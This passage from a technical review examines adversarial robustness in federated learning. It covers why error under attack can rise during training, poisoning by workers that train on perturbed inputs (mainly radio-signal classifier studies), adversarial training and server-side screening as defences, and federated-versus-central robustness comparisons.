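Suppose we train a logistic regression from $w = 0$ by gradient descent, with unlimited data. At $w = 0$, the model gives both classes a probability of one half for every input, so the first gradient step points along the average of $yx$, which is $\mu = (1, 0.02, \dots, 0.02)$. The loss reaches its minimum along $S^{-1}\mu$, the direction that Ilyas and colleagues give for the best classifier between two Gaussian classes. Here, dividing each mean by its noise variance gives $1/0.25 = 4$ for the strong feature and $0.02/0.01 = 2$ for each weak one. Training therefore starts along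 $\mu$ and ends along $(4, 2, \dots, 2)$.

After the first step, $w\cdot\mu = 1.04$, $\|w\|_1 = 3$ and the noise in the score is 0.5004:

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1.04}{0.5004}\right) \approx 1.9\%, \qquad \text{attacked: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1.04 - 0.09}{0.5004}\right) \approx 2.9\%.$$

At the end, $w\cdot\mu = 8$, $\|w\|_1 = 204$ and the noise is 2.828:

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{8}{2.828}\right) \approx 0.23\%, \qquad \text{attacked: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{8 - 6.12}{2.828}\right) \approx 25\%.$$

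Clean error has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value, while error under attack has grown almost ninefold. The weak features contribute half of the final score on an average clean input (4 out of 8), but they account for 200 of the 204 units of weight that the attacker can exploit.

What matters is the ratio of a weak weight to the strong one. Call it $r$. The two errors simplify to

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1+2r}{\sqrt{0.25+r^2}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.97-r}{\sqrt{0.25+r^2}}\right).$$

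| Ratio of weak to strong weight | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (first step) | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.10 | 0.93% | 4.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.36% | 9.9% |
| 0.50 (end of training) | 0.23% | 25% |

On clean inputs, each weak feature contributes 0.02 per unit of weight. The attack subtracts 0.03, leaving −0.01, so increasing the feature's weight worsens performance under attack.

The rise depends on the units of the model's inputs. In the original units, the strong feature has by far the larger mean, so the model learns it first. Dividing each feature by its noise level changes the means to 2 and 0.2 and all the noise levels to 1. The covariance then drops out, so the first gradient step already points in the final direction. (*Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, a 2018 paper, covers this equal-noise case of the formula.) If the attacker can still make the same physical changes, error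 under attack is 25% after the first step and stays there. The final classifier is as fragile as the one trained in the original units.

### Which features come first

Several results suggest that neural networks learn robust features before non-robust ones, as the explanation requires. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis, 2022) uses a standard approximation that treats a very wide network as a linear model on a fixed set of features. Each feature has an eigenvalue, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues sooner. The robust features tended to have the largest eigenvalues. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) also found that networks first learn mainly robust features and then non-robust ones.

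But the order can be reversed. In the data model of *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), the network first partly learns non-robust features, and robust ones catch up later because it trains on attacked inputs. The early phase resembles ordinary training. On data like these, ordinary training could produce a fragile model within a few rounds, leaving little room for error under attack to rise later.

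A more direct test is to measure error under attack while training a model centrally, a control that the 2020 federated test lacked. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) includes such a comparison, without averaging, on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Training past the point of lowest test loss sometimes improved test accuracy, but it made the networks significantly more vulnerable.

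*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack at every epoch for graph neural networks on two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. Clean accuracy rose to a plateau, while accuracy under attack peaked earlier and then declined. The paper also derives an upper bound on vulnerability that grows with the number of epochs. The measured curves are better evidence, because the bound can grow even if vulnerability does not, but attacks on graphs differ from attacks on pixels.

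Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a related finding for natural corruptions such as noise and blur. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, they found that the early layers of an image classifier respond most consistently to clean and corrupted versions of an image near the start of training. When they froze those layers early and trained the rest as usual, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images rose from 39.2% to 42.5%. This is only indirect support, because the corruptions were not optimized against the model.

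Stopping early will not always help, either. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) finds that gradient descent may not reach a robust predictor at any point in training, especially when the attack is limited by a measure other than Euclidean length. FGSM and PGD as used here are such attacks, because they limit the change in each input value.

### Where gradient descent ends up

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Both are probably possible for digits, since people easily read perturbed digits that a network misclassifies. But for some kinds of data, ordinary training provably fails to find a robust and accurate network even when one exists.

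The proofs start from a known property of two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden neurons output $\max(0, z)$. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their direction settles towards a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

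The goal is to find the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Researchers call this preference among solutions that fit the data equally well an implicit bias. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the data in Euclidean distance, which seems ideal for robustness, but with a hidden layer they can put it close to the data.

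In a hypothetical dataset, 100 clusters lie in 10,000 dimensions, half in each of two classes, with their centres at right angles to one another and at distance 100 from the origin. A robust network can give each cluster its own neuron, which outputs zero for all the others. An attacker then has to move an input at a cluster centre by 50 to bring the output to zero. A simpler network can compute one linear score from the sum of the centres, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other. It also classifies every centre correctly, but its score responds to all 100 directions, so a perturbation of length only 10 that moves slightly against each of them brings the score to zero. A change of 0.1 in each of the 10,000 values has this length.

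In general, with $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, the robust network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, and the non-robust one fails at order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that every stationary point of the problem above behaves like the non-robust network when the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. A single perturbation, added to some examples and subtracted from the others, flips the network's classification of all of them. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training brings the loss low enough. However, it covers only Euclidean attacks on training examples, and it requires fewer examples than input dimensions, which rules out MNIST because it has far more training images than pixels. In the paper's experiments, the perturbation still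 flipped almost all examples when the dataset was much larger than the dimension.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes two of these limits by allowing very large datasets and proving the result for new test inputs. It assumes that the data form $k$ clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. The trained network then has a small clean error and is vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network exists that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

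Both theorems describe the limit of training, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Feature Averaging* that convergence to this limit can be extremely slow, with the remaining distance shrinking only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. They instead analyse a finite number of steps and find that each hidden neuron's weights line up with the average of the cluster centres in its class. (This averaging happens inside a network and is unrelated to the server's averaging in federated learning.) Clean accuracy is then nearly perfect, and accuracy under attack at radius $\sqrt{d/k}$ is nearly zero.

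Their assumptions are severe. The input dimension must be of order $k^{10}$ or more, or around ten billion input values for ten clusters. They say this may not be the tightest possible condition.

Li and colleagues also show that if the labels name the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns each centre separately and the network becomes robust. They tested this on MNIST by training one network to tell odd digits from even ones and another to recognize all ten digits, then using both to classify digits as odd or even. The network trained with ten labels withstood PGD better. Federated tests on MNIST usually train with all ten digit labels, so the effect may be weaker there than the two-class theorems suggest.

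The bias towards fragile models also depends on the network and the loss, so it is not a general property of gradient descent. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that, on similar clustered data, replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it makes the trained network robust. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that a logistic regression trained on attacked inputs converges towards the direction with the largest margin under attack.

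These theorems show that long training on clean data can produce a fragile model even when a robust one is available, but they don't predict that error under attack will rise during training. The argument for a rise also requires that the model learn robust features first.

### Rival explanations

The attack itself could also cause a measured rise in error, as the oversized steps in the 2020 test might have. Early in training, the gradients might be too weak or erratic for the attack to find perturbations that would already fool the model.

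Small gradients alone cannot cause the rise in error under attack. FGSM, IFGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. Such rounding is more likely late in training, when the loss on confidently correct answers is close to zero, and it would lower the measured error under attack.

A more serious possibility is that the gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. Vardi and colleagues cite several proofs that networks with random weights already have small adversarial perturbations around any fixed input, so a low measured error under attack in the first rounds doesn't prove that the model was robust then. Early and late gradients also differ. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) compared models after 1, 10 and 30 epochs and found that FGSM succeeded in different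 cases. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020), an adversarially trained network handled images perturbed using its own early versions almost as well as unperturbed images.

The weak-feature explanation also predicts this. A model that relies on different features early on has different gradients, and perturbations aimed at those features will have little effect on the final model. Applying the final model's perturbations to the early models can separate the two explanations. If the early models also misclassify those images, they were already vulnerable and the original attack missed it. If they classify them correctly even after more random starts and smaller steps, the model probably did become more fragile. The worked example avoids this ambiguity because the sign of the gradient gives the best attack on a linear classifier at every stage, so the rise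 in its error under attack is real.

The budget can also produce almost any curve. The table below uses the worked example with different values of $\epsilon$.

| Budget | Error under attack after the first step | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At an attack budget of 0.01, the attack is too weak to cancel the weak features, so they still help and both errors fall. At a budget of 1, it overwhelms even the strong feature, and error under attack stays flat. Error under attack starts and ends at the same value when the budget is about 0.011.

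Real models quickly approach 100% error as the attack budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues report an ordinary MNIST network with 99.31% clean accuracy whose accuracy under attack was 29.45% at a budget of 0.1 and 0.05% at 0.2, on inputs from 0 to 1. Error measured at 0.1 can therefore still change over the rounds, while error at 0.2 will probably stay near 100% whatever happens to the model. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network's accuracy was only 0.99% at 2/255, so a flat error curve at the common budget of 8/255 is almost no evidence about whether vulnerability is growing.

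The remaining alternative explanation is client drift, which might make the averaged model more fragile than any model that central training would produce. It is the only one of these explanations that requires federated learning.

| Explanation | Central training | IID workers | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak features come late | Error under attack rises | Same rise | Compare models at equal clean error |
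| Early gradients mislead the attack | Measured error rises, less so under better attacks | Same pattern | Apply late perturbations to early models |
| Budget is too large or too small | Flat near 100%, or falls with clean error | Same pattern | Repeat at several budgets |
| Local drift | No effect | Small effect, larger with more local epochs | Vary $E$ |

### What is specific to averaging

When every worker takes one full-batch step per round, federated averaging is gradient descent on the pooled data, so the results on gradient descent apply to the shared model. Averaging has an effect of its own only when workers take several local steps or when only some of them take part in a round.

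Federated training can converge to the same classifier as central training even when workers take many local steps between averagings. *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models* (2024) proves that, for linear classifiers on separable data and a small enough learning rate, the direction of the shared model converges to the maximum-margin solution for the pooled data. In the earlier toy case, long local training left the average at 0 when the pooled minimum was at −0.6, because each worker had a finite minimum at which it could stop. The logistic loss on separable data has no finite minimum, so the workers never settle at separate solutions. Convergence is slow, however, with an error of order $1/\log(Lk)$ after $k$ rounds of $L$ local steps, and a real run may stop long before the effect of drift has disappeared.

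With IID data, averaging may even help a little compared with a single worker. Suppose that in the worked example each of ten workers has too little data, so its weak weights vary randomly around the correct value of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. One worker's model then has an error under attack of about 40%. Averaging ten such models shrinks the random errors in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$ and lowers the error under attack to about 26%, close to the ideal solution's 25%. But a central model trained on all ten datasets would get roughly the same benefit, so averaging has an advantage over training alone but not over central training.

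*Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021) describes how the local steps push the shared model towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less. In that paper's setting, this affects the speed of convergence. It might also make the model harder to attack, since Yang and colleagues found flatter loss surfaces alongside better resistance to corruptions, but a loss that is flat in the weights can still be steep in the inputs.

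When workers hold non-IID data, drift can be large and can change which features the shared model learns first, but none of these results determines whether that raises or lowers error under attack at a given round. In the 2020 test, the workers had equal IID shares of the data, so late learning of weak features is a more likely cause of any real rise than drift, unless the workers trained for many local epochs. If late learning is the cause, a centrally trained copy of the network should show nearly the same curve.

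## Experiments in which some workers train on perturbed inputs

When some workers perturb their own training data, the shared model's error on clean inputs can rise sharply, even if every label is correct. In two studies of radio-signal classifiers, three such workers out of ten lowered the model's accuracy by between 17 and about 38 points. These workers did almost exactly what workers do in adversarial training. Whether the procedure harms or protects the model depends mostly on the size of the perturbations, how often the workers recompute them, how many workers do it, and which error the experimenter measures.

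### Ten workers, three attackers

Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, trained a network to recognize a radio signal's modulation, the way the transmitter encodes data in the wave. They used a public dataset with ten types of modulation, split 45,000 training signals among ten workers, and kept 15,000 clean signals at the server for testing. Each worker had an equal share of every class in the IID setting and signals from only three classes in the non-IID setting.

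All ten workers trained normally until round 25. From then on, three of them perturbed all their signals at the start of each round, using gradients of the shared model they had just received. They trained on the perturbed signals with the original labels and sent back their weights without scaling them up.

The paper calls the perturbation FGSM, but its formula has no sign function:

$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\nabla_x L(w_t, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(w_t, x, y)\|_2}.$$

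The limit $P$ applies to the power of the whole perturbation, so a few values can change a lot if the others change little.

By the end of training, the attack had lowered accuracy on clean signals by over 31 points with IID data and over 17 with non-IID data. Wang and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways to corrupt the same workers' data. Random noise of equal power lowered accuracy by about 14 and 13 points, and deliberately wrong labels lowered it by only about 5 and 4. It is odd that perturbed signals with correct labels did several times more damage than clean signals with wrong labels, although the wrong labels always affected the same classes, and seven honest workers could outweigh them.

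Among ten workers, one attacker caused a drop of 11 points with IID data and 5 with non-IID data, while four attackers caused drops of over 30 and about 22 points, so the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of attackers. Among 25 workers, four attackers caused drops of only 10 points with IID data and 2 with non-IID data. The attackers' share of the workers had fallen by a factor of 2.5. The damage fell almost proportionally with IID data, by a factor of three, but much more steeply with non-IID data. The paper's explanation for the weaker effect on non-IID data is that attackers can only damage the classes they hold.

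The follow-up study, *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023), kept the ten workers, the three attackers and the start at round 25. It used a larger network, twice as many signals, and five classes per worker in the non-IID setting, and averaged every result over three runs. It also added a version of PGD that has no random start and divides the power limit among several smaller steps.

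PGD was the most damaging attack at every power level. With IID data and high power, the paper reports that PGD caused 34%, 25% and 8% "more accuracy penalty" than label flipping, random noise and FGSM, respectively. These figures are almost certainly percentage points. In the same experiment, the defence recovered about 37 points and brought accuracy to 74.1%, within a point of training without attackers, so PGD must have lowered accuracy by about 38 points. Subtracting 34, 25 and 8 gives losses of 4, 13 and 30 points for the other attacks, very close to the 5, 14 and 31 in the first study. If the percentages were relative, label flipping would have lowered accuracy by 28 points, which is hard to reconcile with the first study's 5.

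The same calculation works for the non-IID setting, where the reported differences are 28, 20 and 7. All losses below are in percentage points at the higher power level. Most come from subtraction, so they could be off by a point or two.

| Attack by three of ten workers | First study, IID | Later study, IID | First study, non-IID | Later study, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
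| Random noise | 14 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| FGSM | 31 | 30 | 17 | 27 |
| PGD | not tested | 38 | not tested | 34 |

The results differ greatly only for FGSM with non-IID data. Attackers in the later study held five classes instead of three, which fits the explanation that attackers damage the classes they hold, but that study also used a different network and dataset.

### How large the perturbations were

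The perturbations in both papers were very large by the standards of image experiments. Both papers describe them as imperceptible because a plot of a perturbed signal looks like a plot of a noisy one.

The papers give the size as a perturbation-to-noise ratio in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power. To compare the perturbation with the signal itself, subtract the signal-to-noise ratio. In the first study the signals were 10 dB stronger than the noise and the high-power perturbation was 8.1 dB stronger than the noise, so

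$$8.1 - 10 = -1.9 \text{ dB}, \qquad 10^{-0.19} \approx 0.65, \qquad \sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.80.$$

The perturbation had 65% of the signal's power, so its L2 norm was about 80% of the signal's. For comparison, changing every pixel by 8/255 in an image with mid-range pixel values gives a perturbation whose norm is about 6% of the image's.

| Study and power level | Perturbation-to-noise ratio | Length relative to the signal |
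|---|---|---|
| First study, high | 8.1 dB | 80% |
| First study, low | 6.7 dB | 68% |
| Later study, high | 8 dB | 79% or 100% |
| Later study, medium | 4 dB | 50% or 63% |
| Later study, low | 0 dB | 32% or 40% |

The later study has two values per row because it used signals at two noise levels.

The damage fell quickly as the perturbations got smaller. In the first study, the low-power attack caused a drop of over 23 points with IID data, compared with 31 at higher power, and 12 points with non-IID data, compared with 17. In the later study, the drop from the medium-power PGD attack with non-IID data was at most about 18 points, roughly half the drop at high power, and Wang and colleagues describe the effect at 0 dB as very small. Even the weakest perturbations had a norm at least a third of the signal's.

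### Perturbations against a fixed model

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes adversarial training as alternating between updating the perturbed examples and updating the model's weights. If the perturbations stay fixed while the model trains, the results can be very poor.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, studied central training, with no workers. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, froze it, and used 250 steps of PGD to perturb every training image against it, with a budget of 8/255. They kept the correct labels and trained a new network on the perturbed images. Its accuracy on clean test images was 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. A network trained on the original images reached 94.56%, and one trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size reached 90.52%.

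The new network had 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed images it was trained on but 6.16% on the clean versions of the same images, so the clean images were adversarial examples for this network.

Fowl and colleagues explain this with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had studied. When PGD perturbs an image of a dog until the frozen network classifies it as a cat, it adds weak features of cats. The new network trains on these features under the label "dog" and learns to associate them with dogs, so it later classifies clean images of cats as dogs. To test this, Fowl and colleagues perturbed each class towards another chosen class, and the new network confused the same pairs of classes in reverse. They also found that the perturbed images contained a lot of useful information under the wrong labels. When they relabelled the images with the frozen network's predictions, accuracy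 rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

Such a shortcut does not help a network for long in adversarial training. Once the network starts associating cat features with "dog", the next perturbations exploit that association, and the features stop predicting the label.

### The two-class example with perturbed training data

The two-class example from the theory of rising error shows the difference exactly. It has one strong feature with mean 1 and 100 weak ones with mean 0.02, and the fully trained model has a weight of 4 on the strong feature and 2 on each weak one. Suppose that someone perturbs all the training inputs by 0.03 against this model and never updates the perturbations. Because all the weights are positive, FGSM moves every feature by 0.03 towards the wrong class. The strong feature's mean drops only to 0.97, but each weak feature's mean goes from 0.02 to −0.01, so the weak features point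 to the wrong class in the perturbed data.

A new model trained on these data learns exactly that. Dividing each mean by its noise variance, as before, gives

$$w = \left(\frac{0.97}{0.25},\ \frac{-0.01}{0.01},\ \dots\right) = (3.88,\ -1,\ \dots,\ -1).$$

On its own training data the model makes few mistakes, about 1.5%. On clean inputs, where the weak features still have mean 0.02, the strong feature contributes 3.88 to the average score and the weak ones subtract 2:

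$$\text{clean error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{3.88 - 2}{\sqrt{3.88^2 \times 0.25 + 100 \times 0.01}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.88}{2.18}\right) \approx 19\%.$$

The clean error of the original model was 0.23%.

Now let the perturbations follow the model. While a weak feature has a positive weight, the attack shifts its mean to −0.01, so training pushes the weight down. If the weight becomes negative, the attack turns round and shifts the mean to 0.05, so training pushes the weight back up. It can only settle at zero, which leaves the strong feature alone:

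$$\text{clean: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{0.5}\right) \approx 2.3\%, \qquad \text{attacked: } \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{0.97}{0.5}\right) \approx 2.6\%.$$

Compared with ordinary training, clean error rose tenfold, from 0.23% to 2.3%, while error under attack fell from 25% to 2.6%. Whether an experimenter would call these workers attackers or defenders therefore depends on which error is measured.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Better Safe Than Sorry* and prove that the best classifier for such perturbed data has a higher clean error than the best one for the original data. They also consider a perturbation that strengthens the weak features instead of reversing them. This makes the model rely too much on those features, but it is always less harmful than the reversal. In the example here, it would raise clean error only to about 0.45%.

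So far, every worker has trained on perturbed inputs. If only some do, the server's averaging dilutes the effect. The table assumes that each worker has unlimited data and trains until its weights stop changing, and that each attacker perturbs its inputs by 0.03 against the original, fully trained model.

| Share of workers who perturb | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean error | Error under attack |
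|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.23% | 25% |
| 30% | 3.96 | 1.1 | 0.33% | 11% |
| Two thirds | 3.92 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| All | 3.88 | −1 | 19% | 71% |

When 30% of the workers perturb their inputs, the shared model's clean error barely changes and its error under attack falls by more than half, so these attackers would be improving the model. Recomputing the perturbations each round makes no difference at this share, because the shared model's weak weights stay positive. The workers' attack has its intended effect only when most of them take part.

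Fowl and colleagues found the same dilution on real images when they mixed clean and perturbed data in central training. With 80% clean images and 20% perturbed ones, accuracy was 93.65%, compared with 93.90% when they trained on the clean images alone. With an even split, it was 92.20%, compared with 92.48%. When 90% of the images were perturbed, accuracy was slightly higher with them (85.34%) than without them (82.30%). In these tests the perturbed data were mostly useless but did little harm as long as the network also trained on clean data.

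### Why three radio workers did so much damage

Three attackers in ten lowered the radio classifier's accuracy by 30 points or more, although by that measure they should have had almost no effect. The most obvious explanation is the size of the perturbations. Random noise is useful for comparing perturbation sizes because it involves no gradients. Noise on every CIFAR-10 training image lowered accuracy by 4 points, while noise from only three workers lowered accuracy on the radio signals by about 14.

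A larger perturbation budget also counteracts the dilution from averaging. In the two-class example, suppose the 30% of workers who perturb their inputs use a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.03. The mean of a weak feature in their data becomes −0.08, and they return a weight of −8 for it. Averaging 70% of workers at 2 with 30% at −8 gives −1, and the strong weight comes out at 3.88. The model had the same weights when all workers used the smaller budget, so clean error is again 19%. A larger perturbation makes the false pattern clearer, so the attackers learn larger weights for it, and the server doesn't limit how much a single large weight can contribute to the average.

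If these attackers recompute their perturbations against the new shared model, whose weak weights are negative, they push the weak features the other way. The next average has weak weights of 5 and a clean error of about 0.5%, and the error returns to 19% in the following round. Training real networks involves far fewer local steps and would not swing as much, but the results of a run with such attackers could still depend heavily on the round in which it stops.

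How often the workers recompute the perturbations also matters. Once per round, the radio attackers perturbed their whole dataset against the shared model they had received, then trained on it batch by batch while their own weights changed. In standard adversarial training, the trainer perturbs each minibatch against the current weights. Within a round, the radio attackers therefore trained on fixed perturbations, as in the experiment by Fowl and colleagues. Wang and colleagues state that the aim was for the local model to overfit the perturbed data, and one full pass over fixed perturbations gives it a chance to do so.

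Averaging models also differs from mixing data in when clean inputs affect the weights. In central training on mixed data, each update takes clean images into account. A radio attacker trained on no clean signals during a round, and the server combined its weights with the others only afterwards. An experiment in which every worker takes a single full-batch step per round could separate this difference from the effect of size. The average would then be the same as a step on the pooled data, so any remaining damage could not come from drift between the workers.

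Both radio studies measured accuracy on clean signals, and neither reports the shared model's error under attack. Their attacks were designed to exploit a known side effect, cited in both papers, that adversarial training with large perturbations hurts accuracy on clean inputs. Quite possibly, the attackers made the classifier more resistant to FGSM while ruining it for normal use. But the perturbations were nearly as large as the signals, so there may have been nothing useful left to learn. In the two-class example, a budget above 1 reverses even the strong feature, so the "correct" label no longer matches any feature the model sees.

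### Adversarial training as a remedy

If perturbed training data can ruin a model, adversarial training on the same data can largely repair it. This sounds paradoxical, but the reason is simple. If an attacker moved each input by at most $\epsilon$, then the original input lies within $\epsilon$ of the perturbed one. A model that classifies everything within $\epsilon$ of the perturbed inputs correctly must also classify the originals correctly. Tao and colleagues state this as a bound for any classifier $f$, any original distribution $D$, and any perturbed version $\hat{D}$ in which no input has moved further than $\epsilon$:

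$$R_{\text{clean}}(f, D) \le R_{\text{attacked}}(f, \hat{D}).$$

Here $R$ is the average loss. On the left it is computed on clean inputs from $D$, and on the right on inputs from $\hat{D}$ after the worst perturbation within $\epsilon$. The guarantee fails if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's. If the defender's budget is larger, the bound still holds but may be too loose to be very useful.

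In the two-class example with all the data perturbed, adversarial training at 0.03 again gives the weak features zero weight, because their mean is only −0.01 and a further shift of 0.03 can reverse its sign. Clean error drops from 19% to 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues used adversarial training to raise accuracy from about 7% to 83.01%. None of the other defences they tried, such as smoothing the images or adding noise to the gradients, raised it above 25%. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy even on unperturbed data, and they cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91%.

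Some researchers want the attack to succeed because it could keep published photos from being useful for training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) and *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) both treat adversarial training as the main threat to this protection and design noise to withstand it. According to *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), adversarial training fails as a defence if the added noise is so regular that a linear rule can still separate the classes after the defender's perturbations. The trained network then behaves much like a linear model and has poor test accuracy on normal images.

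In federated learning, adversarial training helps with only some untrusted workers. An honest worker can use it on data that someone else has perturbed. But the attackers in the radio experiments perturbed their own data to do harm, and no server can make such workers train properly.

### Screening workers at the server

The server can instead try to recognize the attackers' models and leave them out of the average. This is the approach in Wang and colleagues' second study, under the name USD-FL. The server keeps 500 clean signals from eight of the ten classes, and in each round it runs every worker's model on them. It records the raw outputs and the accuracy of each model, and measures how far apart the outputs of each pair of workers are. From the average of these distances, $\bar\zeta$, it computes a penalty, and then a minimum accuracy:

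$$\text{minimum accuracy} = \xi - \gamma, \qquad \gamma = 5\log(B\bar\zeta)\ \text{ limited to between } 0.3 \text{ and } 0.4,$$

where $\xi$ is the accuracy of the previous shared model on the same 500 signals and $B$ is a constant. If the previous model got 70% right, a worker has to reach somewhere between 30% and 40%. The server averages the models that pass, weighted by their amounts of data as in FedAvg, and sends the result to everybody, including the workers it has just excluded. A worker that fails one round can therefore return in the next.

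Against high-power PGD, the defended model reached 74.1% with IID data and 62.5% with non-IID data. The best competing defences reached 73.1% and 57.7%, but only when the server supplied the number of attackers and when the attack began. Without that information, they reached 52.1% and 39.2%. The abstract reports an advantage of at least 6% over competitors that have full information, but the paper's table of final accuracies shows an advantage of 1 point with IID data and about 5 points with non-IID data. When the attackers mixed different methods and power levels, the advantage with IID data disappeared, and three of the defences ended at around 73%.

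The comparison between workers may contribute less to this result than the paper suggests. With the printed constants, the penalty stays at its lower limit of 0.3 unless $B\bar\zeta$ exceeds about 1.06, and it reaches its upper limit at 1.08. For IID data $B$ is $10^{-7}$, so the average distance would have to exceed ten million for the penalty to rise. In the paper's illustration, the distances between workers range from 0.008 to 0.05. Unless they grow enormously during training, the rule excludes any worker whose accuracy is more than 30 points below that of the last shared model. That could still be a good rule, but the main comparison doesn't include a fixed threshold among its four defences, so it is hard to tell what the distances add.

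A rule based on accuracy detects strong attacks more easily than weak ones. With non-IID data, the server wrongly excluded 0.3% of honest workers under the high-power attack and 12.6% under the low-power one. Plain median and trimmed-mean averaging did slightly worse than no defence against the low-power attack, probably because they discarded honest workers with unusual data. An attacker who knows the rule could also choose perturbations just weak enough to stay above the minimum accuracy, though these would do less damage each round.

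An honest worker with unusual data may also score badly when it first joins. A variant of the defence therefore sets a lower minimum score for recently joined workers. In tests where 10% or 30% of the workers were replaced every ten rounds, the variant outperformed the original by at least 3 points with non-IID data and by almost nothing with IID data.

The 2026 review by Nguyen and colleagues lists this defence under evasion, which they define as an attack on the inputs of a finished model, although the radio attackers perturbed training data. They put RobFL in the same category. This 2024 method groups workers by the direction in which their class centres move and drops the suspicious ones. They report that it often removes every malicious worker when the data are IID and does worse when they are strongly non-IID. RobFL also trains the model to keep its classes further apart, but this barely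 helps against perturbed test inputs. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, it raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 0.71% to 1.26%.

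## Comparisons: is a federated model easier to attack than a centrally trained one?

Federated training gives an attacker one clear advantage, because the server sends every worker a copy of the model. There is little evidence that averaging also makes the model itself more fragile. When attackers know all the weights, ordinary central and federated image classifiers both fail almost completely at the usual perturbation budgets. At a smaller budget, on harder images, the federated model did better than the central one.

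### Why every worker has exact gradients

FGSM, IFGSM and PGD require the network's architecture, its weights and a labelled input, all of which a worker needs for training. The worker's training software already computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and carrying that calculation one step further gives the gradient with respect to the input, so the worker doesn't have to estimate it. The worker also receives the finished model after the last round (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that federated learning increases the need for defences against attackers with full access to the model.

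Participants in federated training may not be able to get the model's weights easily. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) points out that people join Google's keyboard training by installing an app, and that the app's provider can encrypt or wrap the model inside it. To get the weights, a user would have to break the app or decrypt its traffic. This protects a model on phones better than one shared by a group of hospitals that run the training code on their own machines. A centrally trained model that a company ships inside an app is exposed in the same way, so access depends more on where the model runs than on how it was trained.

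### The same attack on both kinds of model

Testing whether averaging itself makes a model easier to attack requires giving the attacker full access to both the central and the federated model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, ran 40 steps of PGD against ordinary models of both kinds on six image datasets. Accuracy fell to zero for both, and they concluded that the two are equally fragile. *FAT* (2020), a paper on adversarial training across workers, makes the same claim.

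Accuracy cannot fall below zero, however, so two models that both score zero may not be equally easy to attack. The test allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network can fail on 99% of images at 2/255. If one CIFAR-10 model failed at 1/255 and the other at 4/255, both would score zero.

In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues divided the data evenly and at random among 100 workers, and the server averaged ten workers' models each round. They attacked with ten-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic set of photographs. They tested the federated and centrally trained models twice, once after full training and once at equal clean accuracy.

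| Test | Central: clean / under attack | Federated: clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, equal clean accuracy | 90.20% / 0.01% | 90.29% / 0.05% |
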